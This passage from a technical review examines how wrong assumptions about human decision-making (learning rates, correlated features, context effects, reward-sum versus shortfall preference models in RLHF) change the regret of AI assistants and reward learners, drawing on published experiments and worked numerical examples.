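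The balance changes if people learn. In the repeated version of the model, the person sees how each case turned out, and their weight for any feature they have seen moves towards the true weight. Suppose each use of the same feature halves the person's error, and the assistant values each round at 90% of the one before. The feature is then worth 9.79 over all future rounds. Overstating a by 0.2 changes the estimate of that value by 4.1, whereas misjudging the person's initial weight by 0.2 changes it by at most 0.26, because the initial weight soon stops mattering.

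Misjudging how fast a person learns does little damage if their first guess was nearly right, since they have little to learn, but it can matter a great deal for the doctor's test 1. If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, ordering all three tests causes an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Ordering only tests 2 and 3 causes an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Ordering all three therefore gives a lower total error from the third patient on. An assistant that assumes the doctor never learns would keep withholding test 1, the most informative test.

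### Tests that overlap

Real test results are rarely independent. A doctor who hasn't measured a patient's oxygen level can guess it from other signs. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, extend the model of Noti and colleagues to people who fill in missing information this way. If two features have a correlation of ρ, someone who sees only x₁ guesses that x₂ is ρ·x₁ and estimates the outcome, whose average is zero here, as

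(h₁ + ρ·h₂)·x₁

The person's weight on the unseen feature now affects the estimate, but they can correct that weight only by seeing the feature.

Noti and colleagues prove that when features are independent, an assistant can do as well as possible by always showing the same ones. Guan and colleagues prove that this can fail badly when features are correlated. The best plan varies the features at first, so that the person learns about each, and then settles on a fixed set. In simulations with two features, the best plan's accumulated error was 93% of the best fixed choice's at a correlation of 0.5 and 53% at 0.99, so at 0.99 the fixed choice produced nearly twice as much error. An assistant that wrongly assumed independence could show the same feature every time, and would then do no better than the best fixed choice.

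Guan and colleagues also tested smaller mistakes. They computed a plan for 600 rounds with one input wrong, then scored the plan in the true model. The wrong input was the person's initial weights, their learning speed, the correlation used to calculate the expected loss, or the rule for how people fill in a missing feature. Guan and colleagues repeated each test 80 times with errors in random directions. The assistant could show one feature per round. The true weights were 1.0 and 0.8, the person's initial weights were 0.2 and 1.3, and the correlation was 0.8.

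| Error in the input | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| 10% | At most 1.6%, whichever input is wrong |
| 20% | 5.9% for the filling-in rule |
| 50% | 19.0% for the filling-in rule, 9.4% for the loss calculation, 1.5% for learning speed |

Drops of 19.0% and 9.4% correspond to roughly 23% and 10% more accumulated error. In the filling-in test, the simulated people still fill in the missing feature correctly, but the assistant's model of how they do it is wrong.

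A calculation with the study's own numbers suggests why this mistake is so costly. Suppose the assistant eventually shows only feature 1, and compare a person who has learned both weights with one who has never seen feature 2 and still gives it a weight of 1.3. The assistant believes that people fill in feature 2 with a factor of 0.4, when they really use 0.8. Leaving out random noise, the average squared errors in the long run are:

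| What the person has learned | Actual error | Error the assistant expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Only the weight of feature 1 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The assistant's model assumes that people rely too little on what they can't see. Under that assumption, the person's exaggerated weight on feature 2 is a useful correction, so the assistant calculates no benefit from teaching them the right weight. Teaching it would actually cut the error by about two fifths.

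The results come from a single two-feature case, so they are a weak guide to how much a real assistant could get wrong. The 50% level also includes many smaller errors, because Guan and colleagues kept every correlation below 1. For example, an upward error in a correlation of 0.8 had to stay below 25%.

### Reminders and encouragement

Information does little to help someone who knows what to do but finds it tedious. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, simulate an app that encourages people to keep doing tasks such as physiotherapy. The app models recovery as a chain of steps that ends at the goal. At each step, the person either does the exercises, which are unpleasant, or skips them and risks losing progress or giving up. They choose the option that looks better given how much they discount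 the future.

The app can do nothing, make the effort feel lighter (for instance, with a badge), or make the person give the future more weight (for instance, by asking them to imagine it vividly). Each prompt works for only one step.

A hypothetical example shows when prompting helps. Each session takes 1 unit of effort and brings a patient one step closer to recovery, which is worth 10. Skipping is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.5. Two sessions from recovery, carrying on is worth 10 × 0.5² − 1 − 0.5 = 1, so the patient does the exercises. Three sessions away, it is worth −0.5, so they don't. If a prompt raises the discount factor to 0.8, carrying on looks worthwhile from up to four sessions away.

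| Sessions left | Without a prompt | With a prompt | Best action for the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Skips | Skips | Nothing |
| 3 or 4 | Skips | Exercises | Prompt |
| 1 or 2 | Exercises | Exercises | Nothing |

If the app wrongly sets the discount factor to 0.4, it predicts that a prompt will raise it to 0.7. It still makes the same decision at every distance from the goal except four sessions, where it sends no prompt because it predicts that none would work. The mistake therefore harms only patients who are four sessions from the goal.

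Nofshin and colleagues prove that every chain model leads to a plan with these three zones, any of which may be empty. They also prove that if the best plan for a person has this form, some chain model produces it, however complicated the person is. The app can then have a wrong model and still have no regret. For example, prompts may backfire on some people. The app's model can't represent that, but it can represent prompts that do nothing, and the best plan in either case is to send none.

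Nofshin and colleagues simulated people outside this class by breaking one assumption at a time, mildly or severely. They compared the app with the best of five other strategies, which included always sending the same prompt and learning without a model of the person's decisions. The score is the app's reward in the sixth episode, averaged over simulated people. The app gains 1 point if the person reaches the goal. It loses 50 points if the person gives up, 1 for each prompt and 0.5 for any other step. Scores closer to zero are better.

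| How the person departs from the app's model | Mild: app | Mild: best alternative | Severe: app | Severe: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal fluctuates | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor fluctuates | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Person makes random mistakes | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Unpleasantness of the effort fluctuates | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
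| App misjudges the distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

In the twelve tests, the app had the better average in ten of the mild versions and seven of the severe ones, although the paper's text gives nine for the mild versions. Where the app's average was worse, most of the differences were within the margin of error. The clear exception was the test of misjudging how far the person was from the goal. In the first row, the app's advantage of about 9 points would mean that about 18 fewer people in 100 gave up, if that were the only difference.

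A simple model of the person usually did better than the alternatives when it was slightly wrong, but often did no better when it was very wrong. This comparison helps a developer choose between methods, but measuring the loss from misspecification would require comparing the app with one that had the correct model. When the unpleasantness of the effort fluctuated, even the oracle that Nofshin and colleagues used as a benchmark did poorly, so the wrong model can't explain all of the app's low score in that case.

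The score also reflects the designer's priorities rather than the person's utility. The basic simulated person gains between 5 and 15 from reaching the goal and between 0 and 1 from giving up, but the app loses 50 points when they give up. An app with this reward might pester someone who would be better off quitting. The main results leave out people who couldn't reach the goal even with the oracle's help, so they don't count the annoyance of prompts sent to those people.

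### Advisers and building partners

People also turn down advice, sometimes for bad reasons. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) propose an assistant that doesn't know the person's reward function and infers the biases that may lead them to reject good suggestions. For example, a driver who keeps refusing a motorway route may dislike motorways or may overestimate the traffic on them. An assistant that ignores the second possibility will stop suggesting a route that the driver would have been glad to take.

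In De Peuter and Kaski's experiments, this assistant earned the person more total reward than assistants that took over the task. Total reward is close to what regret measures, unlike the points in the physiotherapy app. But those assistants gave the person a different role, so the gain may come partly from leaving the person in charge, not only from modelling their biases. A person who makes the final decision can reject both good and bad advice. Combining advice with automation earned still more reward but lost some safety guarantees.

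The most complex task in this group is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trains an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the player knows the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant has to infer what the player wants from what they build and remove. In one case the assistant makes the walls too high, the player breaks one block, and the assistant removes the other blocks at that height. It would have less reason to do this if its model of the player assumed that players often break blocks by accident.

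Laidlaw and colleagues tested two training methods with a simulated player that imitates human behaviour.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Trained with basic PPO, a standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Trained with the best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| Trained with AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

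AssistanceZero predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan. The simulation is matched because every assistant trained with the same simulated player it was later tested with. Basic PPO produced an assistant that didn't help, and the best PPO variant that Laidlaw and colleagues tried helped only a little. An assistant may fail to help because it hasn't learned a good plan, so its failure doesn't prove that the model of the person was wrong.

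Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the human models producing the most helpful assistants combined imitation with planning ahead. Earlier studies had used models that only planned or learned by reinforcement, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such models can behave very differently from people.

Their assistant also helped real players, who needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Real players don't follow the simulated player's rules exactly, so the assistant can evidently help in this game even when its model of the player is somewhat wrong. But a comparison with no assistant can't show how many more actions a perfect model of the players would have saved.

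## Tests on recorded human choices

Recorded choices are a better test of whether a choice model is realistic than simulated ones, because they come from people whose rules nobody knows rather than from rules that a researcher wrote. Researchers fit each model to part of the record and check how well it predicts the rest, the held-out choices. They usually score the predictions by log loss, which is lower (better) when the model gave a higher probability to the option the person picked.

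Researchers can't measure the regret from a decision using recorded choices alone, because the record doesn't include the person's true utility. The nearest substitute is to measure the same preferences again by another method and compare the result with the inferred utility. De Peuter and colleagues did this for one of their four data sets. The model that predicted choices best was not the one that agreed best with the second measurement.

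### Logit models with context effects

One way to add context effects to the logit model is to let every option change the utility of every other. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, call this the context-dependent random utility model. The probability of picking x from a set C is

P(x from C) = exp(Σ u(x, z)) / Σ over y in C of exp(Σ u(y, z))

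where each inner sum runs over the other options z in the set, and u(x, z) is the push or pull of z on the utility of x. In the holiday example, the person was indifferent between flats A and B until decoy D changed the shares to 38% and 60%. The model accounts for this if D raises B's utility by ln(60/38) = 0.457 relative to A's.

That calculation needs both the page with two flats and the page with three. If the site had recorded only the three-flat page, B's lead could equally reflect a real liking for B or D's influence. Seshadri and colleagues prove that, in general, choices from sets of a single size can't determine the model's parameters. With such data, the analyst has to add regularisation, a penalty that favours small or otherwise plausible values. The model also needs a parameter for nearly every ordered pair of items, or 39,799 for 200 hotels, and it can't make predictions about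 a hotel that isn't in the data.

The Linear Context Logit (LCL) avoids the last two problems by working with features such as price. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, give the formula

P(i from C) = exp((θ + A·x̄)·xᵢ) / Σ over j in C of exp((θ + A·x̄)·xⱼ)

Here xᵢ lists the features of option i, x̄ is their average over the set, θ holds the basic weights, and the matrix A shifts those weights according to x̄. In their restaurant example, a diner normally gives fast service and good wine a weight of 1 each. Among cheap restaurants the weights become 2 for speed and 0 for wine, and among expensive ones they become 0 for speed and 2 for wine. If A is zero, LCL is an ordinary logit model.

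With d features, LCL has d² + d parameters. If the choice sets differ enough in their average features to determine these parameters, the fitting problem has a single best solution that a computer can find reliably. Interpreting that solution is harder. Tomlinson and Benson found that people whose choice sets had high star ratings picked more expensive hotels, and they describe such findings as correlations. Someone who wants luxury may search for it, so the list of hotels may reflect the person's taste rather than influence it.

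*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent model in this line, a neural network. The network splits an option's utility into a base utility, the effect of each other option, the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy effect needs only the single-option terms, but a compromise effect, in which an option gains from standing between two extremes, needs the pair terms. The analyst chooses how many levels of these effects to allow. With one level and no features, the network reduces to the model from Seshadri and colleagues.

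DeepHalo had the lowest held-out log loss in all five comparisons with real choices, but context effects explain only part of its lead over the logit model. On 81,086 trips from a London travel survey, log loss was 0.864 with a logit model, 0.683 with RUMnet, a neural model that ignores context, and 0.643 with DeepHalo. RUMnet therefore achieved about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit model on these trips, and it achieved about half on Expedia hotel searches. Much of the improvement thus came from describing people's preferences more flexibly.

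Better prediction also doesn't isolate the base utility. Zhang and colleagues point out that choices identify only relative effects. Even when a person chooses between just two options, j and k, the most that an analyst can learn is

(base utility of j + effect of k on j) − (base utility of k + effect of j on k)

Every choice has some context, so separating the base utility from the context effects takes an additional assumption.

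### Four data sets

De Peuter and colleagues compared five models on choices that other researchers had collected.

- In the hotel data, each participant picked one of three hotels by price and rating. The sets were designed to trigger context effects.
- In the voting-district data, people judged which of two districts was more compact. Six geometric measures describe each district's shape.
- In the car data, people chose among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars with 21 features.
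- In the rental data, people ranked three properties by value, comparing each rent with what they had earlier said the property was worth. De Peuter and colleagues treated the top-ranked property as the choice.

The rental data contain hundreds of choices per person, so the researchers could fit each participant separately. For the other datasets, they fitted one set of weights to everybody.

The table gives the total log loss on held-out choices for five models. The first two are Bradley-Terry and LCL. In the third, by Bower and Balzano, people compare options only on the features that vary most among them. The fourth is CRCS, the neural approximation of a person who chooses well given noisy perception, and the fifth is LC-CRCS, which adds LCL's shifting weights to CRCS.

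| Data | Bradley-Terry | Bower and Balzano | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3432 | 3432 | 3305 | 3371 | 3276 |
| Cars | 7414 | 7416 | 7290 | 7322 | 7345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS predicted significantly better than the three older models on every data set except the car data. On the car data, LCL had the lowest log loss, though its lead over CRCS was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that CRCS did poorly there because they couldn't generate new sets of cars to train it on, since some features, such as price relative to income, depended on the buyer.

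The differences are modest. On the hotel data, the average log loss per choice was 0.944 for Bradley-Terry and 0.882 for CRCS, compared with 1.099 for random guessing. CRCS's results also depend on repeated fitting, because a single run can get stuck on a poor solution. De Peuter and colleagues ran the fit up to 50 times and kept the run that best predicted a reserved part of the training data. When they instead averaged 20 single runs on one random test set, LCL did at least as well as both versions of CRCS on all four data sets.

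### Choosing questions for one person

A system that serves one person usually has far fewer answers to learn from. To test this case, De Peuter and colleagues replayed the records of 75 participants in the rental study. At each step the system picked the most informative question that the participant had answered, looked up the answer and updated its estimates. After each of 25 questions, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the participant's remaining choices.

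Both versions of CRCS predicted those choices significantly better than the older models from the first question on. LC-CRCS was also significantly better than CRCS. LCL had come close to CRCS with hundreds of answers per person but fell well behind with 25 or fewer. De Peuter and colleagues explain that CRCS has several context effects built in, while LCL has to learn them from the answers.

Each model selected its own questions, so each was tested on a different set of remaining choices. Selecting the hardest cases as questions makes the remaining test easier, which may have raised or lowered the relative score of any of the five models. The result is called "expected utility" at one point in the paper's text, but the chart shows the expected likelihood of choices. That likelihood measures prediction and is not evidence that the participants would have received better recommendations.

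An analyst could have used the rental data to estimate the regret from a model's recommendations. Participants had stated what each property was worth to them, so the analyst could subtract the rent, find the best-value property in each question and calculate how much worse the recommended one was. The estimate would be only as accurate as the stated values, but it would measure the loss from the decision itself.

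### Better predictions with worse rankings

Many American states require voting districts to be compact, partly to stop politicians from drawing boundaries to their own advantage, but few define the word. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021), in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, asked people to judge it by eye. Some participants compared two districts at a time, and others ranked sets of 100 from most to least compact. These data allow a different check, since a utility inferred from the pairs should also reproduce the rankings if it captures what people mean by compactness.

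De Peuter and colleagues inferred weights for the six shape measures from the pairs, ranked the districts by those weights, and compared the results with six collected rankings. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ:

τ = share of district pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. De Peuter and colleagues report the agreement with and without regularising the parameters that describe noise and context effects.

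| Model | Held-out log loss | Agreement without regularisation | Agreement with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-CRCS | 3276 | −0.04 | 0.525 |
| LCL | 3305 | −0.36 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 3371 | −0.17 | 0.622 |
| Bower and Balzano | 3432 | 0.217 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 3432 | 0.162 | – |

LCL predicted choices better than CRCS (3305 against 3371, where lower is better), but its regularised weights agreed much less with the rankings (0.286 against 0.622). LCL ordered 64% of district pairs as the participants did, compared with 81% for CRCS.

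The contrast is sharper without regularisation, which the researchers also left out when fitting the models for the prediction test. The three models with the best predictions all had negative agreement, and the two with the worst predictions had positive agreement. LCL put only 32% of pairs in the participants' order, so reversing its ranking would have matched their order better.

The models' predictions differed only slightly by comparison. Bradley-Terry typically gave the chosen district a probability of 52.8%, and LCL gave it 54.1%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This improvement of about one percentage point came with a fall in τ from 0.162 to −0.36.

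### Possible explanations

De Peuter and colleagues suggest that participants differed in what they meant by compactness, because the instructions told them to use their own best judgement. One set of weights can't describe people who care about different things. A flexible model may use its other parameters to fit the disagreement and so distort the weights. De Peuter and colleagues propose a model in which each choice comes from its own utility function, drawn from a distribution over the population.

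The rankings suggest that people disagreed less than this explanation requires. Kaufman and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.77 between two people's rankings of the same 100 districts, and of 0.9 when the same person ranked them again two weeks later. With paired comparisons, people were inconsistent even with their own earlier answers, which differences between people can't explain. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that people switch criteria between pairs, judging one by roundness and another by length. Ranking many districts at once encourages them to use a single criterion.

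The instructions may have added to the difference. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik's *Supplementary Appendix* (2020) shows that some people who ranked districts were also told they would do better the more their ranking resembled other people's. This encourages people to use a shared standard, which asking for "your own best judgement" does not do on its own.

LCL predicted new choices better than Bradley-Terry did, so its context parameters must have captured some real pattern in how people answered. A model that had fitted only random noise would have predicted new choices worse than Bradley-Terry, so overfitting is not a full explanation either.

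That pattern may not have been a context effect at all. With two options and one feature, LCL's log odds are

(θ + a·(x₁ + x₂)/2)·(x₁ − x₂) = (θx₁ + ½ax₁²) − (θx₂ + ½ax₂²)

The right-hand side is a Bradley-Terry model with a curved utility, θx + ½ax², and no context effects. So if people care a lot about the difference between a jagged district and an ordinary one, but little about the difference between a round one and a very round one, LCL will fit their choices well but represent the curvature in their utility as a context effect.

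Suppose θ is 0.5, a is −0.4, and an average district scores 0 for roundness. Districts that score −2, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −1.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so the person slightly prefers the second to the third, but a ranking by θ alone puts the third first. With six features the same happens whenever A is symmetric, and the part θ leaves out can be much larger. De Peuter and colleagues ranked districts by the basic weights, so they may have discarded part of the utility that LCL had learned. Ranking the districts by the whole curved utility would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

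### The role of regularisation

Regularisation raised τ by 0.79 for CRCS and by 0.65 for LCL, far more than the difference between any two models' regularised scores. De Peuter and colleagues tuned the regularisation on one of the six rankings and evaluated the models on all six. This overlap alone can't account for CRCS's lead, because even if CRCS had matched the tuning ranking perfectly, its average on the other five would have been about 0.55. But all six rankings measure the same idea of compactness, so tuning on one uses information about the others. A developer with only the paired choices could not have tuned the models this way.

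The researchers also tuned the two models differently. For LCL, they adjusted only the strength of a penalty on the matrix A. A large enough penalty makes A zero and turns LCL into Bradley-Terry. Agreement was −0.36 at one end of the tuning range, 0.162 at the other and 0.286 at a setting in between. For CRCS, they used their understanding of the model to choose the noise levels, allowing almost no errors in comparing attributes and setting σ, the noise in people's direct estimates of utility, close to 25.

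In the cognitive model, someone with such noisy estimates would practically ignore them and judge by which district is higher on each measure. CRCS was trained on simulated people whose σ was rarely above 4, and the description of this test doesn't mention retraining, so the neural network may have been extrapolating far beyond its training data. The score of 0.622 is evidence for this tuned version, but only weak evidence for the cognitive theory behind it.

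De Peuter and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the advantage of both CRCS versions over the older models, using a Wilcoxon test across the six rankings. With six pairs of values, that test can't produce a p-value below 0.015. They probably treated the 25 repeated fits of each model as separate evidence.

A plain average of the six shape measures, which uses no human choices, would have been a useful benchmark. According to Kaufman and colleagues, this average has a correlation of 0.95 with their compactness score, and the method behind that score predicted new rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. By a rough calculation, the plain average would order about 85% of district pairs as the participants did, slightly more than CRCS did. However, experts must pick the six measures. Kaufman and colleagues also warn that nationwide correlations hide local failures. One common measure, for example,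 has a correlation of 0.99 with their score in Indiana and −0.7 in Maryland. Still, if equal weights do as well as the best inferred weights, the paired choices added little to what the experts already knew.

### Choosing a model by its predictions

A developer who picked the model with the lowest log loss for the districts would have chosen LC-CRCS. Without the rankings to guide the regularisation, its weights would have been almost unrelated to what people see as compact. Log loss is the right criterion for a system that only forecasts choices of the same kind, such as how many people will book each hotel on a page. For a system that acts on the inferred weights, the developer also needs a second measurement of what people want, with one part used to tune the model and another to test it.

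Kendall's τ measures agreement with a ranking, not regret. It counts every pair of districts equally, while a system that recommends one option only needs to rank the best one first. A model with a τ of 0.622 might therefore put a poor option first and cause more regret than a model with a τ of 0.286, which might cause none.

Models that imitate the steps of human decisions face the same difficulty. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, use a two-stage model of how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. The person first simplifies each feature, for example by considering whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and then combines the simplified features into a choice. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant and measured the share of held-out choices it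 predicted correctly.

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The two-stage model and logistic regression were about equally accurate for the real participants. In the two-stage model of one participant, the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression can't represent such a rule because it gives every feature a fixed weight. The two models would sometimes recommend different patients, but their accuracies for this participant, 78% and 76%, are too close to show which one describes the person correctly.

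Cousins and colleagues could check the rules themselves only for the simulated people. One simulated person gives a patient one point each for having dependents, spending more than six years on the waiting list and gaining more years of life than the other patient, then adds random noise to the difference in points. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time, which neither logistic regression nor a decision tree showed clearly. Its accuracy was 76%, against 74% for logistic regression, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer it. The test favoured the two-stage model because the simulated people used simple rules of the kind it is built to find.

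## Experiments with people who are given a goal to pursue

Researchers can study real people and still know the true utility if they give participants a goal to pursue. Such an experiment has five steps:

1. Participants learn a task and its scoring rule, such as a delivery game in which each move costs $1 and a delivery earns $50.
2. They watch pairs of short clips from the game and say which one they prefer.
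3. A system that doesn't know the scoring rule infers one from their answers, using an assumed choice model.
4. The system works out the best way to play under the rule it inferred.
5. The researchers score that play by the real rule.

The score shows the system's regret directly. Ghosal and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with seven volunteers. Larger experiments have examined what people judge when they compare two clips.

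### Two ways to judge a clip

Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge each clip by how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall "regret", which here refers to the behaviour in the clip, not the system's decision.

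Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in what they count as a clip's utility. Write R for the sum of the rewards in a clip and V for the most that a perfect player could still earn from a given position. The shortfall is then

S = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

and the two models are

reward-sum model: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

shortfall model: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(A) − S(B)))

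When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected result with the best expected result available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

An invented example shows how the models can predict different choices. A van is ten moves from its destination, so a perfect player could still earn $50 − $10 = $40. In one clip, the van drives three moves straight towards the destination. In the other, it drives three moves away and picks up two coins worth $1 each.

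| Clip | Reward sum | Still possible afterwards | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 43 | 0 |
| Away, with two coins | −1 | 37 | 4 |

The reward-sum model predicts that 88% of people prefer the coins, while the shortfall model predicts that 98% prefer the direct route. If 98% choose the direct route, a system that assumes the reward-sum model can explain their answers only by inferring that each coin costs $2. It also learns nothing about the cost of a move, because both clips contain three moves.

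### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game about driving a delivery van on a 10×10 map. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Participants first played the game, then compared clips of up to three moves. Of 143 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 answers.

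The shortfall model predicted these answers better.

| Model | Log loss per answer |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Reward sum | 0.620 |
| Shortfall | 0.573 |
| Shortfall with adjustable weights | 0.548 |

In the adjustable version, the best-fitting weights were 0.94 for the end position and 0.53 for the start position, relative to 1 for the reward sum. Participants cared about where the van ended up, but they didn't fully account for how good its starting position was. So the shortfall model is also misspecified, though less so than the reward-sum model.

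The systems differed much more in how well they played. Knox and colleagues scale performance so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, so regret is 1 minus the score. Using the first 1,437 answers, a system that assumed the shortfall model scored 0.999, while one that assumed the reward-sum model scored −12.7, far worse than random play.

Most of that loss probably comes from a gap in the data rather than a wrong model of how people choose. In these first pairs, both clips always had the same number of moves before the game ended, so adding $2 to the value of every move would not change any answer predicted by the reward-sum model. But a move that costs $1 would then earn $1, and the best plan would be to drive around forever. A score of −12.7 fits a van that never delivers and keeps paying for fuel. This gap would have caused trouble even if participants had judged the clips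 by reward sum.

Knox and colleagues then collected more answers, including some about clips that ended early, and fixed the reward after the end of the game at zero. With all 1,812 answers, both systems scored above 0.9, which the researchers consider near-optimal. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the reward-sum system's score fell back to −12.7.

They also split the answers into smaller training sets. With about 180 answers or more, both systems were always near-optimal. With about 36 or 90 answers, the shortfall system scored significantly higher (p = 0.003 and 0.007), and with about 18 the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.076). On this map, the wrong model reduced performance mostly when answers were scarce or the pairs were badly chosen. The loss could be larger on other maps. When Knox and colleagues applied the inferred rewards to 100 of them, the reward-sum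 system failed to reach near-optimal play about twice as often as the shortfall system at two training-set sizes, but the systems performed about equally well at four others.

Knox and colleagues also ran the four-way comparison that was missing from the simulated design tasks. They generated answers on 100 random maps with the shortfall model and with the reward-sum model, then had systems that assumed each model learn from each set of answers. For both sets, the system that assumed the model behind the answers did best. With 30 answers, the matched shortfall system was near-optimal on 83 maps and the matched reward-sum system on 73. Assuming shortfall when the answers came from the reward-sum model did more harm than the reverse.

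The shortfall model is therefore the riskier assumption if it is wrong. This doesn't worry Knox and colleagues, because their participants didn't seem to judge by reward sum, but it would matter to a developer who had taught people to do so.

### Changing the person instead of the model

A developer can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), again with the delivery game.

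- **Displayed quantities.** Participants saw each clip's reward sum or shortfall while they compared the clips. Nobody told them to use it. A real developer couldn't do this, because calculating the numbers requires the very rewards that the system is trying to learn.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the target quantity and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them.
- **A reworded question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgement by reward sum, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage judgement by shortfall, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

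For each group, they checked how well the target model predicted the answers and how often a system using that model learned near-optimal play.

| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Fit to the target model | Learned play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantity | Reward sum | 39 / 42 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Displayed quantity | Shortfall | 43 / 42 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
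| Training | Reward sum | 10 / 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Reward sum | 10 / 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | No real change | Better |
| Reworded question | Reward sum | 9 / 9 | Slightly better (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Reworded question | Shortfall | 9 / 9 | Slightly better, not significant | Better |

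People's answers are easy to influence, but a closer fit to the model didn't always lead to better play. Participants trained to judge by reward sum did so, yet the system learned less from them than from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that made the van drive endlessly: even perfect reward-sum answers can leave the penalty for a move undetermined. In the new game, shortfall training had no measurable effect on fit, but the system still learned to play better.

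The new game replaced the van with a spaceship and used different rewards, to imitate a developer who trains people on one task and then needs their judgement on another. Participants taught the shortfall model found it harder to concentrate than those taught the reward sum (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already judged largely by shortfall. The shortfall model fitted the untrained participants better than the reward-sum model fitted those trained to use it.

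Questions can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared two kinds of shortfall, one that counts luck and one that counts only the quality of the decision. They asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, to encourage the kind that counts luck. The significant shift was towards the kind that counts only the quality of the decision. The system still learned better play when it assumed the kind that counts luck.

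The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. In the training experiment, each group's roughly 500 answers came from only ten people, but the tests treat every answer as independent. The researchers judged the improvements in play from performance curves, without a statistical test. They also removed and replaced people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the reward-sum group and only 1 of 11 from the shortfall group, so the groups may not have stayed comparable despite random assignment.

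The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. Those trained on the reward sum had to say which path had the highest "score so far". This question is about arithmetic, so the results don't show how much training alone would change the answer to "Which path do you prefer?"

### What raters expect of the system

The shortfall model compares a clip with perfect play, but a rater may doubt that the system will play perfectly. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge behaviour against what they expect the trained system to achieve. V in the shortfall formula then becomes the reward the rater expects this system to earn from each position.

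In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose a perfect driver would earn 90 on the cliff road and 80 on the inland one, while a clumsy driver would average 20 on the cliff road and 70 on the inland one. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. If the car turns out to be clumsy, following that preference earns 50 less on average than taking the inland road.

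Dandekar and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, and the system follows the rater's error-free comparisons of single steps, the expected loss is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The division by 1 − γ allows for the system making the same mistake at every step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could cost up to 100, although the loss is much smaller if the system rarely reaches the situation in question.

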